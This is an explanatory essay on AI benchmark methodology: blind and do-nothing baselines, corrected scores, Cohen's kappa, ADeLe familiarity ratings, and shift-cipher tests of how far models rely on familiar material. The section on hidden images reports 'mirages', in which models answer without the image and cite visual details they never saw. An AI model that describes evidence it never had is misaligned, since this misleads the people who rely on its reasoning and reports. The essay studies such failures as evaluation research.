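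For an agent, the equivalent of a blank report is doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passed 35% of the airline tasks.

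The inactive agent passed because some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the airline's database unchanged. τ-bench checks for this, so it can't distinguish an agent that looked up the ticket and applied the rules from one that never read the request.

Other benchmarks give inaction too little credit. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites the observation that some web-agent graders give a zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details. Knowing when not to act is a skill, so removing the impossible tasks from τ-bench would make the test less complete.

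Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers report the scores of trivial agents. Some later benchmarks do this or something similar. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, includes a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. Random key presses passed several of the original checks too easily, so the designers tightened, replaced or dropped those checks.

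*DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulated search for drug targets, includes a world with no real targets. An agent that names no targets in that world gets 15 points for restraint. But the scoring program scores a missing submission the same way as an empty one, and six of the eight runs that earned these points had submitted nothing.

A baseline can also do part of the task, as long as it doesn't use the skill being tested. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable source, remove duplicates and submit the result. Agents based on Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a simple script without a language model scored 96.8. The surrounding software did the difficult steps for the agents, such as retrying failed downloads. The grader also checked only the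 form of a submission, so invented records scored as well as correct ones. When the researchers left the difficult steps to the models and checked the submitted records against the true ones, scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

### The corrected score

Suppose a system passes a share $S$ of the items on a test and the baseline passes a share $B$. The raw gain, $S - B$, is hard to compare between tests, because a system can gain at most 10 points over a baseline of 90% but up to 90 points over a baseline of 10%. Dividing by the largest possible gain gives the corrected score:

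$$C = \frac{S - B}{1 - B}$$

It is 1 for a perfect system, 0 for one that only matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse.

The same formula follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose a system can properly solve a share $k$ of the items and does as well as the baseline on the rest. Then

$$S = k + (1 - k)B$$

and solving for $k$ gives $k = (S - B)/(1 - B)$. If this model is right, the corrected score is the share of items that the system can solve by skill.

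Imagine an agent that passes 60% of a set of tasks on which inaction passes 38%. Its corrected score is

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.38}{1 - 0.38} = \frac{0.22}{0.62} \approx 0.35$$

The agent achieved about 35% of the possible improvement over doing nothing. On the same scale, the GPT-4o agent's 35% score on the airline tasks becomes about −5%, slightly worse than doing nothing.

For error counts, lower is better and perfection is zero. If the baseline leaves $E_B$ errors and the system $E_S$, the corrected score is

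$$C = \frac{E_B - E_S}{E_B}$$

The best model on MIMIC-CXR made about 18% fewer significant errors than the template (2.08 versus 2.53). On IU-Xray the reduction is 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Zero errors may be unachievable, because two good radiologists can describe the same scan differently. Even an expert's report would have some "errors" when compared with another expert's. If experts averaged 1.0 of these per report on MIMIC-CXR (an invented figure), the largest possible gain would be 1.53 and the best model's share of it would rise to 29%. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build cheap tools to do their work for them, allows the best achievable score to be something other than 1. It measures how much of the gap between an uninformative answer's score and the best achievable score the agent closes.

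The corrected score is unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. In the original ComtradeBench, the leading agents' corrected score is 0.7/3.2, or 22%. If the script had scored one point lower, their corrected score would have been 40%. The evaluator then needs a harder test, because no correction can recover differences that the test barely measures.

### Cohen's kappa and the choice of baseline

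Researchers in many fields already use this formula under other names. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 to measure how far two raters agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree on average if each rater's answers were shuffled randomly across the cases. If the answer key is treated as one of the raters, $p_o$ is the system's score and $p_e$ is the average score of a guesser who gives each answer as often as the system does.

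This guesser isn't always the best blind performer, and Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 show how much that can matter. They were right 96.6% of the time. Someone who forecast tornadoes as often as Finley, but at random, would have been right 94.7% of the time, so kappa is

$$\frac{0.966 - 0.947}{1 - 0.947} \approx 0.36$$

Meteorologists report that Finley's tornado forecasts were a 36% improvement over chance. But always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, so Finley's corrected score is negative when that majority answer is the baseline.

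Both results are correct. Finley could tell more dangerous days from less dangerous ones, which a random forecaster can't do. But most of his tornado warnings were false alarms, and a plain count of correct forecasts penalizes a false alarm as much as a missed tornado. An evaluator should therefore say which baseline a corrected score uses. Kappa is suitable for testing whether a system's answers are related to the truth at all, while the majority answer is a better baseline for testing whether the system is right more often than a fixed rule.

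### Hiding the picture or the question

A hidden-input test is easy to run on questions about images, because the evaluator can leave the image out. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored between 57% and 94% on 960 such questions with the images, and between 49% and 60% without them. GPT-6-Luna fell from 88.4% to 54.3%, which gives it a corrected score of 75%.

Guessing is much harder if the system has to write its own answer. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model scored 53.6% with the images and 6.6% without them. In three attempts without the images, it answered 67 of the 522 questions correctly at least once but only four all three times, so most of its successes were luck. Many of the 67 questions had two possible answers. One of the others asked what had created a "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing. The model answered that it was a flash flood, and cited uprooted trees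 and exposed roots in a picture it had never seen.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call such invented pictures mirages. They tested four leading models of the time on six image and video benchmarks. Without the visual input, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The table shows the results for three of the models on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, with corrected scores calculated in two ways.

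| Model | With images | Without images | Corrected by its own blind score | Corrected by the best blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 32% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 34% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 54% | 43% |

Comparing each model with its own blind score makes Gemini 3 Pro look especially good because it did poorly without the images. Its low score may partly reflect real reliance on the images, but a model can also score low by sensibly refusing to answer when the image is missing, which doesn't make the questions any harder to guess. Comparing every model with the best blind score applies the same standard to all, and Gemini 3 Pro still leads, by a smaller margin.

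Evaluators can test text benchmarks by hiding the question and showing only the answer choices. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports this test for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with ten choices per question. A small model trained on the choices alone picked the correct answer 41% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The designers of MMLU-Pro had used a language model to write extra wrong answers, intending to make guessing harder. But the small model scored much lower on the original MMLU with the same procedure, so the extra answers probably contained clues.

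### The same correction in bits

Accuracy records only whether the final answer is right. Suppose a weather model has good reason to raise the chance of a tornado from 2% to 30%. It has learned something useful, but its best guess is still "no tornado", so its accuracy doesn't change. A measure called V-information captures this kind of gain. It is the uncertainty about the answer without the input minus the uncertainty with it:

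$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

$Y$ is the answer, $X$ is the input that the baseline lacks, and $V$ is a family of models, such as all neural networks of a certain design. $H_V$ is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any model in the family can achieve. The blind model also has everything else the sighted model has, such as the wording of the question.

For example, suppose one clinic finds fractures in half of its X-rays and another finds them in 10%. Without the X-rays, the uncertainty is 1 bit per patient at the first clinic and 0.47 bits at the second. Suppose also that a model with access to the X-rays gives the correct answer a probability of 90% for every patient at the first clinic and 95% at the second. The remaining uncertainty is 0.15 bits at the first clinic and 0.07 at the second, so the X-rays supply 0.85 bits and about 0.4 bits respectively. The model gives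 the correct answer a higher probability at the second clinic, but the X-rays contribute less there because the answer was easier to predict without them.

Dividing each figure by that clinic's blind uncertainty gives shares of about 85% and 84%. This is the same calculation as the corrected score for error counts, but with bits of uncertainty in place of errors. The model removes nearly the same share of the uncertainty at both clinics, even though the X-rays supply only half as much information at the second.

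The definition sets $H_V(Y)$ as the best the model family can do without the input, so a fair baseline requires training a separate model without it. Removing the images from a model trained with them may produce a weaker baseline and so exaggerate what the images contribute. However, the method needs the probabilities of the possible answers, which many commercial systems don't provide.

### Weak baselines

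A weak baseline makes the tested system look better than it is. Suppose a model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro. Its corrected score is 67% against random guessing. The small model that scored 41% after training on the answer choices scored only 23% when given the choices without that training. The corrected score is 61% against the untrained version and 49% against the trained one.

It is therefore risky to conclude from one blind model's failure that a benchmark can't be guessed. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), which presents a set of questions about first-person video, reports that a language model with 8 billion parameters scored 23.8% without the video, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. It concludes that the questions contain few clues to their answers. The result shows that this model couldn't use any such clues without training on similar questions, but a larger model, or one with that training,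 might.

Asadi and colleagues removed the images from the training set of ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and trained a small text-only model on the remaining questions and answers. On test questions it hadn't seen, the model outscored all the leading image models in the comparison and beat the human radiologists by more than 10% on average. It couldn't have learned to read X-rays, so it had evidently learned patterns in how people and programs write such questions.

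These patterns can be very simple. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that include unanswerable questions to test whether a model admits when it can't answer. In part of one benchmark, a classifier that used only the question text perfectly separated the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones. The designers had made the unanswerable questions by removing options or using standard wording, so a system could have learned when to decline without using the accompanying pictures.

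Instructions can also lower a baseline's score. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks without the images. It scored lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. Benchmark designers often use the guessing instruction to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss some.

### Baselines with some real skill

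A strong baseline can also be misleading, because it may have some of the skill that the test is meant to measure. Suppose the four choices in a chemistry question are complete statements and only one of them is true. A good chemist can use the knowledge being tested to pick it without reading the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that a high score from the choices alone therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark or a model is flawed. It recommends reading the model's written reasoning to find out how the model chose. This can reveal badly written questions, but the reasoning should be read with caution because, as the mirages show, it can describe evidence the model never had.

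The right baseline depends on which skill the claim is about. A blind model that works out "flash flood" from "muddy channel" and "rescue workers" has used real knowledge of the world. That model is a suitable baseline for a claim that a system can interpret pictures, but not for a claim that the system understands how floods behave.

A trained baseline can overcorrect in another way. It shows how well a model can score using the clues in a benchmark, but the tested system may never have learned them. If the system hasn't trained on anything like ReXVQA, its correct answers may come from the X-rays, even on questions the text-only model can answer. The trained baseline and the system's own blind score therefore give a range for the correction, and a claim is safer if it holds at both ends.

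Combining many baselines can also make a test look more guessable than it is. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models correctly answered 2,190 of 4,751 image questions, or 46%, without the image. But if five models guessed at random on questions with four choices, at least one would be right 76% of the time. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for finding flawed exam questions, instead uses a majority vote of three models that see only the answer choices. With random guessing on four choices, at least two of the three would be right only 16% of the time, so luck matters much less.

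### Passing the baseline's items by skill

Even with the right baseline, subtracting its score can hide real skill. The imagined agent with 60% could have reached that score in different ways. Suppose 38 of 100 tasks are impossible, so an agent that does nothing passes those 38. One agent correctly refuses all 38 and completes 22 of the other 62. Another attempts all 38 and fails them, but completes 60 of the other 62. Both have a corrected score of 35%, though the second completes nearly every possible task and the first only about a third of them. The formula assumes that a system without the skill to solve an item still has the baseline's chance of passing it, which is false of an agent that acts when it should refuse.

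Separate scores for the possible and impossible tasks would show the difference. They would also clarify the GPT-4o agent's result, since its 35% could mean that it completed more than half of the possible airline tasks or none of them. To check whether an agent refuses for the right reason, an evaluator could pair each impossible request with a nearly identical possible one, such as the same change to a refundable ticket. If the agent got credit only for handling both correctly, an agent that does nothing would score zero.

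Some evaluators delete the items that a blind system can pass instead of subtracting its score. Asadi and colleagues' B-Clean method removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five choices.

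GPT-5.1 may still be able to interpret microscope images. The deleted questions probably include many that it could answer either from the image or by guessing from the text. Every model guessed wrong from the text on the remaining questions, so any model that still relies partly on the text will tend to do badly on them. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

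A better test of whether a system uses an image is to change the image so that the right answer changes too. A system that relies on the text will repeat its old answer, even if that answer was correct for the original image.

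## Rating how familiar and guessable each test item is

A corrected score compares a whole test with one baseline, but most tests mix routine items with unusual ones. Most of an airline's customers want something ordinary, such as a refund for a cancelled flight. A few want to know what happens to a connecting ticket if the baby on the booking turns two during the trip. An agent with stock answers for the ordinary requests can do well overall, and a corrected score won't show which requests it fails. To find out, an evaluator has to rate each item separately.

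Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 test items in this way and ran 15 language models on them. The items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and the researchers call the rated collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". They published the study in *Nature* in 2026 under the same title, with the same items and models.

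### ADeLe's rubrics

ADeLe has 19 scales, each with a written rubric. Eleven rate how much an item relies on an ability, such as logical reasoning, and five rate how much knowledge it requires in a field, such as natural science. The other three rate atypicality, unguessability and volume, which make an item easier or harder without changing the skill it is meant to test.

All the scales except unguessability run from 0 (no demand) to 5+. As a rule of thumb, a random group of 1,000 people should nearly always include somebody who can solve a level-3 item, while a level-4 item takes a group of 10,000.

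Atypicality is how unlikely an item is to have appeared in places such as websites, textbooks and tests, so an item with a higher rating is probably less familiar. The table gives an example from the rubric for each level.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact item appears many times and its answer is well known | "What is 2 + 2?" |
| 1 | The task is very common and the item probably appears often | Finding the derivative of sin(x) |
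| 2 | The task is moderately common, but few people will have seen the item in this exact form | Describing a molecule from its chemical notation |
| 3 | The task is somewhat common, but the item is quite rare | Adding a 16-digit number to a 17-digit one |
| 4 | The item is infrequent, or its presentation is unusual | Working out which of five characters are liars from what they say about each other |
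| 5+ | The task is unlike anything in the usual sources | Designing 20 Formula 1 circuits in the shapes of constellations |

The rubric reserves level 5+ for tasks that don't occur in standard tests or benchmarks. All of ADeLe's items come from benchmarks, so the collection provides little evidence about how models handle truly novel tasks.

Unusual wording can also raise the rating of an ordinary question. One of the level-4 examples is a long question about "neurolinguistic processing models" and "increased metabolic activity". The rubric paraphrases it as "which part of the brain lights up when we learn new words". A model whose training data often included the plain version may easily answer the elaborate one. Training on reworded test items can raise scores considerably, so this kind of rating error matters.

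Unguessability is the percentage chance that a random guess would be wrong. It is 50 for a true-or-false question, 75 for a question with four choices and 100 for an open question. A question that asks for a day of the week counts as having seven choices even if it doesn't list them.

The rubric counts only the number of choices, so it doesn't account for any clues in them. A ten-choice question from MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks in ADeLe, has an unguessability of 90. For the small model that learned to answer 41% of the questions correctly from the choices alone, the real figure is 59. A yes-or-no loan decision would score 50 even at a bank that approves nearly everybody. A blind baseline gives a better estimate where an evaluator can run one.

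Volume is how long a competent person would need to read and complete the item. Level 1 goes up to a minute, level 2 up to 10 minutes, level 3 up to 100 minutes and level 4 up to 1,000 minutes, or about 16 hours. Volume matters because long items can make a system look less skilled than it is. A system that gets 95% of simple additions right will pass an item that requires ten correct additions only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), although no single addition is any harder.

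### How the ratings were made and checked

Rating 16,108 items on 18 scales takes almost 290,000 judgements, far too many for people to make, so Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o. For each judgement, it received the rubric and the item, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5, except for unguessability, where it counted the answer choices instead.

Five of the researchers then rated a sample of 50 items on each of the 18 scales, with three people rating each item. If their ratings of an item were two or more levels apart, they discussed it until they agreed. Otherwise they took a majority vote. The researchers measured agreement with an index that is 1 if all the ratings are identical and about 0 if they are as scattered as random ratings, and they considered 0.7 good.

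| Scale | Agreement among the people | GPT-4o's agreement with the people's final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Atypicality | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Volume | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Average of all 18 scales | 0.83 | 0.86 |

GPT-4o therefore agreed with the group about as well as its members had agreed with each other. On a six-level scale, though, an agreement of 0.83 roughly corresponds to two ratings that typically differ by one level. The atypicality ratings can usually separate level 1 from level 4, but a difference between levels 2 and 3 is unreliable.

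The choice of rater doesn't seem to matter much. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, whose agreement with human raters on atypicality was 0.77, and with a much smaller Llama model, which reached 0.85. Because GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, they checked whether its ratings were less accurate on questions it couldn't answer. For atypicality, the correlation between its rating errors and its wrong answers was 0.02, though this is based on only 50 items.

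The ratings also give a profile of each benchmark. Zhou and colleagues identify five with uniformly low demands across all 18 scales, including atypicality. Four of them (Date Arithmetic, MCTACO, TimeDial and TimeQA) test reasoning about time, and the fifth consists of mathematics questions from the GRE and GMAT, two admission tests for graduate study. A high score on any of these supports only a modest claim of competence, because the items are easy and fairly ordinary.

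The researchers had already left out of ADeLe any benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's level scored 75% or more, and any multiple-choice questions with fewer than four choices. AI tests in general may therefore be more familiar and easier to guess than those in ADeLe.

### Reading an ability from a curve

The ratings make it possible to describe a system by the difficulty it can handle instead of by its average score. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues took these steps:

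1. For each level of the scale, select the items that have that level of science demand and no higher level on any other scale. This leaves out items that a model might fail for some other reason.
2. Calculate the share of the selected items that the model gets right at each level.
3. Fit a smooth falling curve to these shares. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

In its usual form, such a curve is

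$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s(d - a)}}$$

where $d$ is the item's demand, $a$ is the ability and $s$ is how steeply success falls. If the demand equals the ability, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

Llama-3.1-405B had a science ability of 4.3. It got 62% of the selected items right, but that average depends on the number of items at each level. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower the average to below 40%, while the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability, would stay the same. The mix of items can matter even more. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

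This way of measuring ability still does not correct for familiarity. The first step removes items that are too unusual for their level of science demand, but keeps very familiar ones. A famous graduate-level physics question counts as hard even if the model has memorised the answer. To correct for this, an evaluator has to use the atypicality ratings directly.

### How well the three ratings predict success

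Zhou and colleagues also trained programs to predict from the ratings alone whether a model would get a given item right. They measured the predictions by AUROC, which is how often a program gives a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The table compares programs that used different sets of ratings. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

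| Ratings used | Items from the same tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Only atypicality, unguessability and volume | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The other 16 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

On items from the same tasks, the three ratings alone achieve about 70% of the full set's improvement over guessing (0.24 out of 0.34). Zhou and colleagues conclude that these features predict a large part of models' success, and that popular benchmarks therefore don't measure quite what they are said to.

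Only atypicality measures familiarity, and it ranked tenth of the 19 ratings in importance, while unguessability ranked second, so it would be wrong to infer that 70% of success is due to familiarity. Removing all three ratings also lowers AUROC by less than 0.02, so the other 16 contain nearly all of the same information. The researchers note that atypicality and volume correlate strongly with the other demands, so these two ratings may predict success largely because unusual and long items tend to be hard.

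Another result in the *Nature* version supports this explanation. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5, and that rating alone gave an AUROC of 0.73, almost as good as the three ratings together.

The results therefore don't show how much of the models' success came from familiarity. The atypicality ratings make only a small separate contribution, but familiarity could also explain some of the contribution they share with the difficulty ratings. The models are also old, and the newest dates from around the beginning of 2025. The best, OpenAI's o1, got 84% of the items right. Current models would probably get more right, leaving fewer failures to predict.

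Microsoft says the method predicts success with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, not the share of predictions that were correct. The distinction matters because GPT-4o got 71% of the items right, so always predicting success would give 71% accuracy.

### Success at a stated level of familiarity

With a rating for every item, an evaluator can estimate how well a system would do if all the items were equally familiar. One suitable model combines the ability curve with the chance of guessing:

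$$P_i = g_i + (1 - g_i)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\,d_i + c\,f_i)}}$$

Here $P_i$ is the chance that the system gets item $i$ right, and $g_i$ is the chance of guessing it, which is 0.25 if unguessability is 75. The item's demand is $d_i$ and its familiarity is $f_i$, which could be 5 minus its atypicality. The evaluator estimates $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the system's results. A more able system has a higher $a$, while $b$ and $c$ measure how much demand and familiarity affect its results. The guessing part has the same form as the model behind the corrected score.

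The evaluator then sets $f_i$ to the same value for every item, leaves the demands unchanged, and averages the predicted chances. The result is a statement such as "the system would get about 75% of these items right if all of them had an atypicality of 4".

Suppose $a - b\,d_i$ is 0.5 for an open question of average demand, and $c$ is 0.6. At an atypicality of 1, familiarity is 4, so the sum in the exponent is 0.5 + 2.4 = 2.9 and the chance of success is 95%. At an atypicality of 4, familiarity is 1, so the sum is 1.1 and the chance is 75%. If $c$ were zero, both chances would be the same, and the evaluator would have found no sign that the system depends on familiar items.

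The parts of this method are well established. Psychologists have long used curves with a guessing term to analyse exams. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple model of this kind, without the guessing term, to all 19 ratings, and it predicted success slightly less well than their main method (AUROC 0.80 versus 0.84). They used it only for prediction, but they suggest that a similar analysis could control for atypicality, unguessability and volume. The proposal here goes one step further, by reporting a system's success at a fixed level of familiarity.

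Such an estimate is only as reliable as the data near the chosen level. If a test has hardly any items with an atypicality of 4, the estimate at that level depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

### A customer-service agent

A simpler version of the correction uses two groups of items instead of a curve. Suppose an agent handles 850 of 1,000 test requests correctly (85%). Reviewers sort the requests into 800 routine ones and 200 unusual ones. The agent got 760 of the routine requests right (95%) but only 90 of the unusual ones (45%).

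A company that wants to use the agent can reweight these two rates by its own mix of cases. If half of its requests are unusual, the expected success rate is

$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 45\% = 70\%$$

The agent would then fail twice as often as the test suggested, 30% of the time instead of 15%, without having changed at all.

The same grouping improves the corrected score. Suppose stock replies would have handled 60% of the routine requests and 10% of the unusual ones, or 50% of the whole test. The agent's corrected score is 70% overall, but about 88% on the routine requests and 39% on the unusual ones, so the overall score represents neither group well.

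Most of the uncertainty comes from the unusual requests, because there are fewer of them. With 200, the margin of error on the 45% is about 7 percentage points. If the test had contained 100 requests in the same proportions, only 20 would have been unusual and the margin would have been about 22 points. An evaluator should therefore include more unusual cases than occur naturally and use the weights to restore the natural proportions.

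Reweighting assumes that the agent will do as well on each group in its new job as it did in the test. This assumption may fail if the new company's unusual requests differ in kind from the test's, such as medical emergencies instead of complicated tickets. The company also needs to know what share of its requests falls into each group, which it can estimate by sorting a sample of past requests by the same rules.

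Those rules should distinguish requests that are rare at this company from requests that are unfamiliar to a language model. A question about taking a cello on board may be rare at the company but familiar to the model because it is common on the web. Another request may arrive every day but be unfamiliar because it concerns an internal voucher scheme that no public text describes. To forecast success, a company can use whatever grouping best separates the agent's successes from its failures, but it needs ratings of what the model is likely to have seen to judge how much the agent relies on familiar material.

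### Objections to the ratings

The most obvious objection is that the raters can't see the training data. GPT-4o judged atypicality from the text of each item, and no rater could have guessed from reading a ZebraLogic puzzle that Olmo 3's training data contained about half the set. Agreement between people and GPT-4o doesn't solve this, because both can make the same mistake. For models with public training data, an evaluator could search the data for a sample of items to check whether those with low atypicality ratings have more matches. Evaluators can't do this for other models, so the ratings remain an informed guess.

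The ratings can also become outdated, because an item that was rare when GPT-4o rated it may since have appeared in papers, discussions and new training sets. The rubric's example of a novel task, Formula 1 circuits shaped like constellations, has been on the web since the preprint came out in March 2025. Old ratings tend to understate how familiar items are now, so a newer model may get too much credit for solving "unusual" ones. Evaluators should date their ratings and redo them for models trained later.

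The hardest problem is that less familiar items also tend to be more difficult. The rubric's examples include 2 + 2 and the sum of two very long numbers. The long sum is less familiar, but it also has more steps in which to make a mistake. If a system fails it, we can't determine from the rating alone whether the cause was the unfamiliarity or the extra steps.

The imaginary customer-service test shows how much this can matter. Suppose the reviewers also sorted the requests into simple and complex ones, with these results:

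| | Simple | Complex | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 720 of 750 (96%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| Unusual | 36 of 50 (72%) | 54 of 150 (36%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

Three-quarters of the unusual requests are complex, compared with one in 16 of the routine ones. To adjust for this, the evaluator can estimate the agent's success rate on each group if 80% of the group's requests were simple, as in the test as a whole. The rates become about 93% for routine requests and 65% for unusual ones. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 28, so complexity accounts for a substantial part of it.

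Which gap to use depends on the purpose. A company whose unusual requests are as complex as those in the test should expect 45%, whatever the cause. The adjusted figures are better for judging how much the agent depends on familiarity, but they can overcorrect. Reviewers may have called some requests complex just because they had never seen anything like them, and adjusting for complexity would then also remove part of the effect of familiarity. The adjustment also relies heavily on the 50 complex routine requests and the 50 simple unusual ones, since the test has no others of either kind.

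An evaluator can report both gaps and treat the difference between them as uncertainty about the cause. More data of the same kind would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't show whether "complex" partly means "unfamiliar". To find that out, the evaluator needs pairs of items that are equally difficult but differ in familiarity.

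## Testing systems on unfamiliar versions and new problems

Some skills supply pairs of items that are about equally difficult but not equally familiar. Anyone who can sort words from A to Z can also sort them from Z to A, for example, though few people ever need to. An evaluator can keep the procedure the same, make the task, the input or the answer less usual, and see how far success falls:

$$D = S_{\text{usual}} - S_{\text{unusual}}$$

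If a system sorts 80% of lists correctly from A to Z but only 32% from Z to A, the difference, $D$, is 48 points. If the two versions are equally difficult, more than half of the system's success on the usual version depended on familiarity.

### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "omf". To decode either word, one moves each letter back by the size of the shift, so a shift of 12 is no harder than 13. But 13 is far more common on the web, where people use it to hide spoilers.

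In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, on shift ciphers. They encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 possible shifts, and the prompt always gave the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. These are the three most common shifts on the web. With any other shift, including 2, it decoded less than 3%.

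Someone who had learned the general procedure would decode a shift of 2 about as well as a shift of 1 or 3. GPT-4 had evidently learned to decode particular ciphers instead. It was still doing more than recalling memorised answers, since few of these news sentences can have appeared online in encoded form.

The same thing happened with other tasks. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on four of them.

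| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an acronym | From the first letters of the words | 76% | From the second letters | 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Arithmetic | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Writing in Pig Latin | Usual ending, "-ay" | 39% | Invented ending, "-uv" | 13% |

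The common arithmetic task is converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. For sorting, McCoy and colleagues added a control using ascending and descending order, which web texts mention about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in either direction (82% and 80%), so reversing an order doesn't always lower accuracy.

### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues also kept the shift at 13 and made the decoded sentences less likely by replacing some words in the news sentences with unlikely ones and then shuffling the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4's accuracy was 51% on the original sentences and 13% on the shuffled ones, so about three-quarters of its success depended on the answer being a likely sentence.

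Bayes' theorem suggests why. The probability of an answer given the coded text depends on two things:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

The first factor is how well the answer fits the code, and the second is how likely the answer was before anyone saw the code. A shift cipher has only one correct answer, so the second factor should make no difference unless the system is unsure how to decode the letters.

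One test sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own". Suppose a model's decoding of the letters favours "owl" by 4 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" to end that sentence. The model will then favour "own" by 250 to 1. If its decoding favoured "owl" by 100,000 to 1, it would favour "owl" by 100 to 1 overall. Better decoding therefore reduces errors of this kind even if the preference for likely sentences stays the same.

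When GPT-4 could hardly decode a cipher, it relied almost entirely on which text was likely. Given a sentence about a university professor encoded with a shift of 10, it produced the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

In a formulaic domain, this preference usually helps because the most common answer is usually right, but it does harm in exceptional cases. A system with the same preference might read an unusual dose in a medical record as the standard one, and the error would barely change the system's average score.

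### Reasoning models

In 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Accuracy was much higher, but it still depended on how likely the answer was. On the shift cipher, o1 decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely.

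For o1, the gap between common and rare versions of a task almost disappeared. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Nearly perfect scores can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When it decoded shift ciphers into less likely sentences, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

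They also counted the tokens o1 used while reasoning. It used far more on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common ones, even when its accuracy was almost the same. Token counts can therefore reveal an effect of familiarity that doesn't show up in accuracy. On the other three pairs of tasks, o1 used about the same number of tokens for both versions.

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of these experiments on the leading models of 2025 and 2026. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) used shift ciphers, but with GPT-4o and a small Llama model, both from 2024. With a shift of 12, GPT-4o got at most 36% of the natural-language items exactly right, and the Llama model got none. GPT-4o also decoded the meaningless string "udnler coptzh", with a shift of 3, as "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe", turning the first half into an English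 word.

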